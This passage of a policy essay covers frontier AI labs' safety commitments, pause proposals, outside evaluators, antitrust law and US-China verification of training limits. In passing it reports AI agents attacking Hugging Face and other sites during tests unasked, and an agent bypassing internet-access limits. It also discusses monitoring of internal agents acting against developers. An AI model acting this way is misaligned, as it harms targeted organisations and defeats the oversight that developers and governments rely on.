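Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised more, including to publish a safety framework by a set deadline. Most of the large American companies did so, though xAI's was only a draft. Mistral and Zhipu published nothing in time. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro months earlier without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept them. Such disputes were hard to settle because the commitments let each company set its own limit on acceptable risk and judge whether its models exceeded it.

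When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each turned off some safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Each company learned something its own staff might have missed. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but let safety testing continue. The tests covered models already on sale, so neither company had to give up any lead.

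### The promise to pause becomes conditional

Anthropic had made a stronger promise on its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

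These exceptions make a pause least likely when the race is closest, as in the 2013 race model. Anthropic's exception is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous, whatever their rivals did.

By June 2026 Anthropic was offering to pause on different terms. It said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out Anthropic's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. No existing agreement between the companies provided for any of this.

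### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which did not bind their employers. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

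Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

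Amodei had earlier dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI as untenable. He still did not propose a halt to training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, in three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it.
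- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed the same day that the industry should "pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested withholding new capabilities from the public instead. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

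Four rivals took a public position on the same proposal within a day, which supports the view that a small community can coordinate informally. But only Anthropic and OpenAI promised anything specific, and they promised to accept monitoring, not to slow down.

### What outside evaluators can see

In October Anthropic began to keep its pledge. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

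Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute over what reviewers could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over this because they worried about trade secrets. Information needed to judge a model's risks can also be commercially valuable. Companies also choose their own evaluators, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid offending them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the original pledges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*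 but thought neither company had delivered the full access it had promised.

A common evaluator could still act as the neutral monitor that Bostrom recommended, and a trial has shown that several developers would accept one. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited records of the models' reasoning. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. If METR did this continuously, it could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping a joint promise without revealing their methods, but nobody has yet given it such a promise to check.

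### Pauses that were not joint

The two companies did stop some of their work in 2026, but each decided to do so alone.

| Company and time | What it stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during tests |
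| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent in training had bypassed limits on internet access |
| Anthropic, November to January | Initial training of its next flagship model for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

In each of the first three pauses, the company had an urgent problem of its own and would have had reason to stop even without competitors. These pauses are evidence that developers will accept some delay after a serious incident, but not that they can coordinate one.

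Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided the next generation of models needed better safeguards than the company then had. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, which made up for part of the lost time. The delay was six weeks, almost as long as the median model has stayed in first place, so Anthropic was taking some risk, though it could still improve and sell the models it had already trained. Amodei said the delay would last longer if the work was not satisfactory by January.

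OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI lacked this information despite its many ties to those rivals.

### Two proposals for a common limit

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each proposed a way to get AI developers in general to show restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to control the pace of development. He suggested that companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government should be able to block a training run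 or a release. He still opposed stopping AI development, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed capability thresholds instead of a waiting period. A developer that reached a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the plan to an essay that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published eight days earlier.

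OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model that gives the correct next piece an average probability (geometric mean) of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. The companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same test text and the same unit of text, and a model that had seen the test in training would look better than it was. OpenAI said it would publish its progress on the measure despite the commercial sensitivity.

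Amodei's waiting period would be easier to verify than OpenAI's thresholds, because an evaluator inside the company could see when a model was finished and when staff began to use it. But 90 days might be too short for a dangerous model and needlessly long for a safe one. OpenAI's thresholds would adapt to the danger, but somebody would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Publishing progress could help in either case by making secret leads harder to build, though, judging by the 2013 model, companies that find they are nearly level may cut more corners.

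### Allied governments test models together

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and in April 2024 they agreed to test models together. A wider network met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya and Singapore have no defence treaty with the United States, so the network extended beyond America's treaty allies. The members agreed to share research and develop common testing methods, but made no binding commitment to regulate.

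The British and American institutes produced the most practical results. In late 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. In 2025 the American institute found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one working day. Their governments' alliance makes this work easier because the institutes can share sensitive findings about cyberattacks and weapons. But the institutes depended on the companies for access to the models and could not stop a release.

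Both governments then changed their institutes' purposes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and gave it a greater focus on crime and national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and described it as a point of contact for industry rather than a step towards regulation. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Joint testing continued, and the two institutes examined Kimi K3 together in 2026, so scientists can keep measuring a danger together even when their governments no longer agree on how to respond to it.

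Allied governments disagreed openly at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including France, Canada, Japan and China, signed a non-binding statement calling for AI to be inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy. The United States and the United Kingdom, where the most important AGI projects of 2020 were based, refused to sign. Vice-President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

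### Rules in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest in making safety compulsory. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, or imposing a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on sale before August 2025.

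Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI signed the voluntary code that explains how to follow the law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Several of these companies have their headquarters in the same part of California, yet they did not share a view of regulation. The law applies to all of them whether or not they signed, because it covers any company that sells a model in the EU. Europe's influence comes from its market and would be much the same if the developers were based elsewhere.

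California is a better example of concentration making regulation easier, because most of the leading American companies operate there and a single state can regulate them. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

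A company can obey a law like SB 53 without changing much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. He worries that any required risk report will be easy to manipulate if its author ignores its purpose.

The states' powers are also uncertain. In 2025, some Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws it considered too burdensome. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants people to be able to sue companies for harm even if the companies complied with the law.

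### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. Biden had issued an order requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In June 2026 Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

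Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control in the one-page Accord. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor checks again, and an independent board committee reviews the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

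Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and it does not limit what a company may train or release. On 3 December officials and companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and its board committee should aim to meet. Nobody can yet say whether the signatories have kept the Accord, but outsiders will be able to check whether they appointed auditors on time.

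The 2026 Accord is more specific about oversight than the 2023 commitments were, and it brought xAI's owner into an agreement with its American rivals. But the move from promising tests to promising audits of those tests took three years and a series of serious incidents. Axios journalists observed in *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026) that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

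### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

A joint pause may be illegal in the United States, where the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, which lawyers call the rule of reason. But they hold some kinds of agreement illegal without hearing any justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead explains that a court could treat a pause this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

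Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state governments could sue even if federal officials did not.

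The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others building similar models would pause until they met agreed safety standards. Felstead compares several ways to organise such a pause.

| Who triggers the pause | Legal risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Nobody can be sure the others will follow |
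| A shared auditor with a separate contract with each company | Moderate, because one company's failed test still restrains its rivals | A court might treat the contracts as one agreement |
| The companies, under a formal agreement | High | A court might condemn it without considering safety |
| A law passed by Congress | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

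Features such as commitments, notification, inspections and penalties would make a promise credible to rivals, but they are also the clearest evidence of an illegal agreement. Concentration makes this problem worse because the leading companies all fall under the same competition law, and regulators already worry about how few of them there are. European competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, so permission from Washington would not be enough for companies that sell there.

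In September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement that would make paid AI services less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. They will have to show that the companies made an agreement, which may be difficult when the main evidence is a series of public endorsements. Even a weak case can discourage companies from holding further talks with each other.

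Companies had asked for clearer rules before this. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce competition law, have since opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead recommends guidance on when a pause would be judged by the rule of reason, but thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks or at least make them possible.

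In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use safety talks to hide ordinary collusion. A narrow rule that let them discuss tests and pauses, but not prices or customers, would address much of this concern. Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing safety research or warning one another about attacks, and the companies have done both for years.

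### Investors and the advantage of the leader

A company that slows down also has to explain the decision to its investors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay in training. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes the tension between asking for restraint and raising large sums to build more capable systems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a slowdown could suit Anthropic because he thinks it is winning the race, and he does not want the industry to regulate itself.

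Amodei replies that caution can be good for business. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. This could spread practices such as publishing risk reports, which burden a company less than losing a good researcher. It is less likely to lead to a long pause, because companies value being first more than any recruit. Mowshowitz adds that a leading company that tries to set an example also speeds up the race.

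Common rules would reduce the pressure from investors, since a delay that applied to every company would set each of them back less relative to the others. Companies could also reduce it by continuing to invest and slowing only the release of new models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares this to medicine, where companies develop many drugs but must test them before selling them. The comparison works well for misuse by customers but not for the dangers that prompted Amodei's essay, which can arise before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a model can help build its successor without ever going on sale.

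### Rules that suit only large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company shapes regulation to keep out smaller ones. Anthropic can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but a business adapting many small models cannot. The usual answer is to regulate only the largest developers, as SB 53 does by combining thresholds for computing power and revenue. This protects small companies but leaves out people who modify a capable open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

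Allied governments differ on this partly because their interests differ. The United States has most of the frontier developers and stands to lose most if strict rules slow them down. Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Britain has since called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed it. Full agreement may not be necessary, because a company that sells everywhere can follow the strictest rule for all its models, and the EU, California and the Accord already ask for overlapping measures, such as risk assessments or monitoring. But only governments with authority over a developer or its market can make it comply, and for a limit on training that means mainly the United States.

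### Would China overtake?

The most common argument against any American slowdown is that Chinese developers would keep going. Amodei partly agrees, and rejects a full pause because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. But he wants tighter controls on chips so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. Chinese critics therefore suspect that the plan is meant to hold China back.

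Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He also argues that China might not advance the frontier quickly once it caught up, since following is easier than leading. He thinks that if China were the only worry, the United States would have ways to manage it. The evidence on distillation gives his argument some support.

This reply applies only to delays shorter than the open-weight lag of four to seven months. Anthropic's six-week delay is short enough, and so is a single wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next. But if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, repeating that wait for two generations of models could shorten the American lead by four to six months, which is most or all of it.

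## Cooperation between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The United States could slow its AI development for a few weeks without China's help, but not for a year. Developers in these two countries own almost all of the computing power for AI and all of the best models, so the United States would need the consent of China, and almost no other country, for an agreement covering the most advanced models.

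Having so few parties should make agreement easier, because two governments have only one relationship to manage, while ten have 45. But two rivals also have more reason to compare their gains, as the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). If each state values a deal at its own gain minus the average gain of all other states, then in a world of two states, a deal that gives each of them 10 is worth nothing to either. In a world of ten, the same deal between two of them is worth about 8.9 to each, because the other eight gain nothing.

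Rival states have reason to cooperate against a catastrophe that would hurt them both, since neither would get much comfort from the other suffering equally. On this reasoning, the United States and China should find it easiest to agree about accidents, terrorism and loss of control, and hardest to agree about anything that changes which of them is ahead.

### Advice from a workshop in 2018

In 2018 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit organisation, held a workshop on AGI and the great powers. Baum and Krakovna took part. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended in their report on the workshop, *Artificial General Intelligence*, that governments begin with concrete, low-stakes issues, which would give them precedents and contacts for harder negotiations later. They also wanted to build a lasting community of experts who trusted one another and could coordinate quickly in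 a crisis.

They expected language to cause some of the difficulty. A Western negotiator might define good AI as AI that respects human rights, which would be a poor starting point with a government that understands those rights differently. They also warned against treating China as a single actor with a single plan, because many Chinese agencies and companies have their own aims.

### What the two governments agreed

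| When and where | What the two governments did | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | Joined 26 other countries and the EU in recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | Any common rules or tests |
| May 2024, Geneva | Held a day of talks on AI risk | No joint statement or date for a second round |
| March and July 2024, United Nations | Each co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI | Neither resolution was binding |
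| November 2024, Lima | Affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how to check it |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | Began a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Agreed, according to American officials, that humans must take part in major military decisions | No published text |

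Britain invited China to the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park despite objections from some British politicians. China signed the summit's declaration but did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed there to work with companies on testing new models.

At Geneva, the American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. A foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side, which suggests China saw the talks partly as diplomacy about its whole relationship with the United States. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

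The Lima statement mattered because China had not previously promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The United States, Britain and France had made that promise in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same. But neither side is known to have planned to let a machine decide, so the promise probably did not require either to change its plans. It also did not cover anything that happens before the decision, such as an AI system wrongly warning a president of an incoming attack.

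In July 2025 the two countries published competing plans. The American plan's goals included winning the AI race and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. The Chinese plan combined safety measures with support for open-source AI and help for poorer countries.

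An organisation open to every country could represent people whom a deal between two powers would ignore. But China would host it, and the Trump administration was hostile to such global bodies. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later the administration agreed to talk to China directly, which is some evidence that having fewer parties helps.

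### Talks between scientists

Scientists began their own talks in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought Chinese and Western researchers together at Ditchley Park in England. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines for AI systems, which should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power improperly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers about their abilities. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare together for emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. A meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 focused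 on keeping advanced systems under human control.

This was close to the community of experts that Duettmann and colleagues had recommended. Scientists can discuss a limit without committing their governments to it, and can learn which words mean the same thing to both sides. Their influence on policy is hard to measure. Both governments later endorsed human control, but the principle is popular and they might have endorsed it anyway. Neither government has adopted the more demanding red lines as binding rules.

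### The dialogue of September 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under Trump in New York, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the two trade teams, conducted the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

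Trade officials meet often and have the authority to make bargains, so this arrangement gave the AI talks regular meetings and senior attention. It also tied the talks to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks may end too.

Xi then visited Washington, where the two presidents endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The governments promised another exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

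An incident channel deals with a danger that both governments share. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. A hotline would help only if each side believed the other, so they would also need to agree in advance on what evidence to share, such as the agents' logs.

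The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the same article, asked whether the governments would define an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a cyberattack and a market crash would each need different officials. A narrow definition might leave out an important case, while a broad one would force governments to reveal failures they would rather hide.

### Did the November exchange take place?

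According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. This account does not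 mention a limit on military systems.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. They might then do little more than approve them.

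Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump gave no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. He had said at the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

It was not clear that any of this was the exchange promised in September. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result or said that the session had taken place. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected therefore remains a plan. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

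The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. This would test the relationship more than the statements so far, because both governments would have to ask something of their own companies.

### What rivals can share

Some cooperation on safety can itself be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) sets out four risks for a state that works with a rival:

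- The research may make dangerous capabilities more advanced everywhere.
- It may help the rival more than it helps the state itself.
- It may reveal secrets, such as military knowledge or the weaknesses of a model.
- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example through a flaw hidden in shared software.

The paper applies these tests to verification mechanisms, shared protocols, evaluations and common infrastructure, and finds the first two the most promising. A protocol here is an agreed procedure, such as one for reporting incidents, so it need not reveal anything about how to build a model.

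Verification research looks for ways to prove that someone has kept a rule, so most of it does little to make AI more capable. The two governments also have a reason to do it together, because neither would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. Chinese officials already worry about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips. The main danger is that joint work could teach each side how to defeat the device. Publishing the design and inviting both sides to attack it before it is installed would reduce that danger, as long as each government also checks the finished hardware.

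Evaluations are more sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon has to cover the difficult steps, so a rival could learn those steps from the questions and correct answers. The results might also reveal a gap in a country's defences. A developer that saw the questions could train its model on them and make it look safer or more capable than it is.

Governments could still share parts of an evaluation. Each could keep its own questions about weapons but agree with the other on how many attempts a model should get, how testers should try to bypass its safeguards, and what level of performance should cause alarm. They could try the method on harmless questions and compare results. The exchange that Bessent proposed would fit within these limits.

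Sharing safety research that is already public reveals nothing new, but the research can still make AI more capable. OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 joint research on human preferences later helped turn language models into useful chatbots, which intensified the AI race. Work on detecting deception or understanding a model's internal reasoning might also have commercial uses. Sharing such research is still likely to be worthwhile where rivals would otherwise deploy the same systems with less knowledge of their faults, though some of the benefit could be lost if developers take more risks because they feel safer.

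| What rivals might share | Could it leak secrets? | Could the rival misuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designs for verification devices | Little, if the design is public | It might learn how to evade them |
| Procedures for reporting incidents | Little | It might send false reports |
| Methods of evaluation | Some | It might prepare its models for the test |
| Questions about weapons, and the results | A great deal | It might use them to build weapons |
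| Published safety research | None that is new | It might use it to improve its products |

### How to verify a limit on training

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until it had passed certain safety tests. Each would want to know that the other was not secretly breaking the rule.

A training run of this size is hard to hide because of the hardware it needs. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. Including cooling, the chips would use around 45 megawatts of electricity, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A developer with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years.

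A limit on training is easier to check when most computing power is in a small number of large data centres, as it is now, because inspectors could regularly visit dozens of sites but not thousands of offices. Satellites can also see data centres of this size and their power and cooling equipment, and a few manufacturers supply the chips.

They would still need to learn what the chips were doing without seeing a company's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which takes its name from one of DeepMind's language models. It has several steps:

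1. The governments track chips from the factory, so that each knows roughly how many the other has.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally records a coded fingerprint of the model's weights.
3. The developer keeps a record of every large training run.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match their fingerprints to the record.
5. They repeat small parts of the training, on computers that both sides trust, to make sure the record is true.

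Inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips. If a country had a million chips and used 32,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 100 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the 32,000. A single large site would require far fewer checks, because a larger share of its chips would be involved.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six approaches that states could combine. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they worked independently, all six together would have a 98% chance. The three hardware approaches would miss a secret data centre, leaving the other three with an 88% chance of detecting it. According to the paper, engineers have not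 yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars on evading verification. Much of the hardware they would need may already be unrecorded. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that the chips already smuggled into China would be enough for about 20 forbidden training runs at once. An agreement that counted only newly made chips would miss these. China would have to declare them, and the United States would have to offer it a reason to do so, such as an amnesty.

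The limit would also become less useful over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a developer could reach that capability after two years with about 3,600 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more sites under inspection.

Verification can begin before there is a treaty. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, to settle a dispute about how accurately instruments could measure a test. Two years later both ratified a treaty limiting the size of such tests. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try out monitoring devices at one data centre in each country.

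### Models that inspectors cannot find

None of these methods would work on weights that a developer has already released. Using a model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size at which China's draft rules would require an export licence, occupies 1 terabyte at 4 bits per parameter. It fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

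Inspectors who looked for sites with 32,000 chips would never notice that server. Nor would they notice anyone removing the model's safeguards.

The two governments could agree to stop the release of more capable models and could monitor the large services that run open models for customers. A pause on training would also keep users of existing weights from getting much better ones. But the agreement would have to accept that anyone may have the most capable model already released, so both governments have a reason to negotiate before the next dangerous release.

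### Bostrom's plan for foreign shareholders

Even a verified limit would leave each country afraid of what the other might do with AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests reducing this fear by letting people and governments everywhere own part of the companies that build it.

Bostrom describes a model in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to foreigners, including rival governments. He gives 20% as an example of a limit on any one country's holding. The host government would regulate safety and could stop the companies from training or releasing a dangerous model. But it would promise not to nationalise the companies, impose special taxes on them or force foreign owners to sell.

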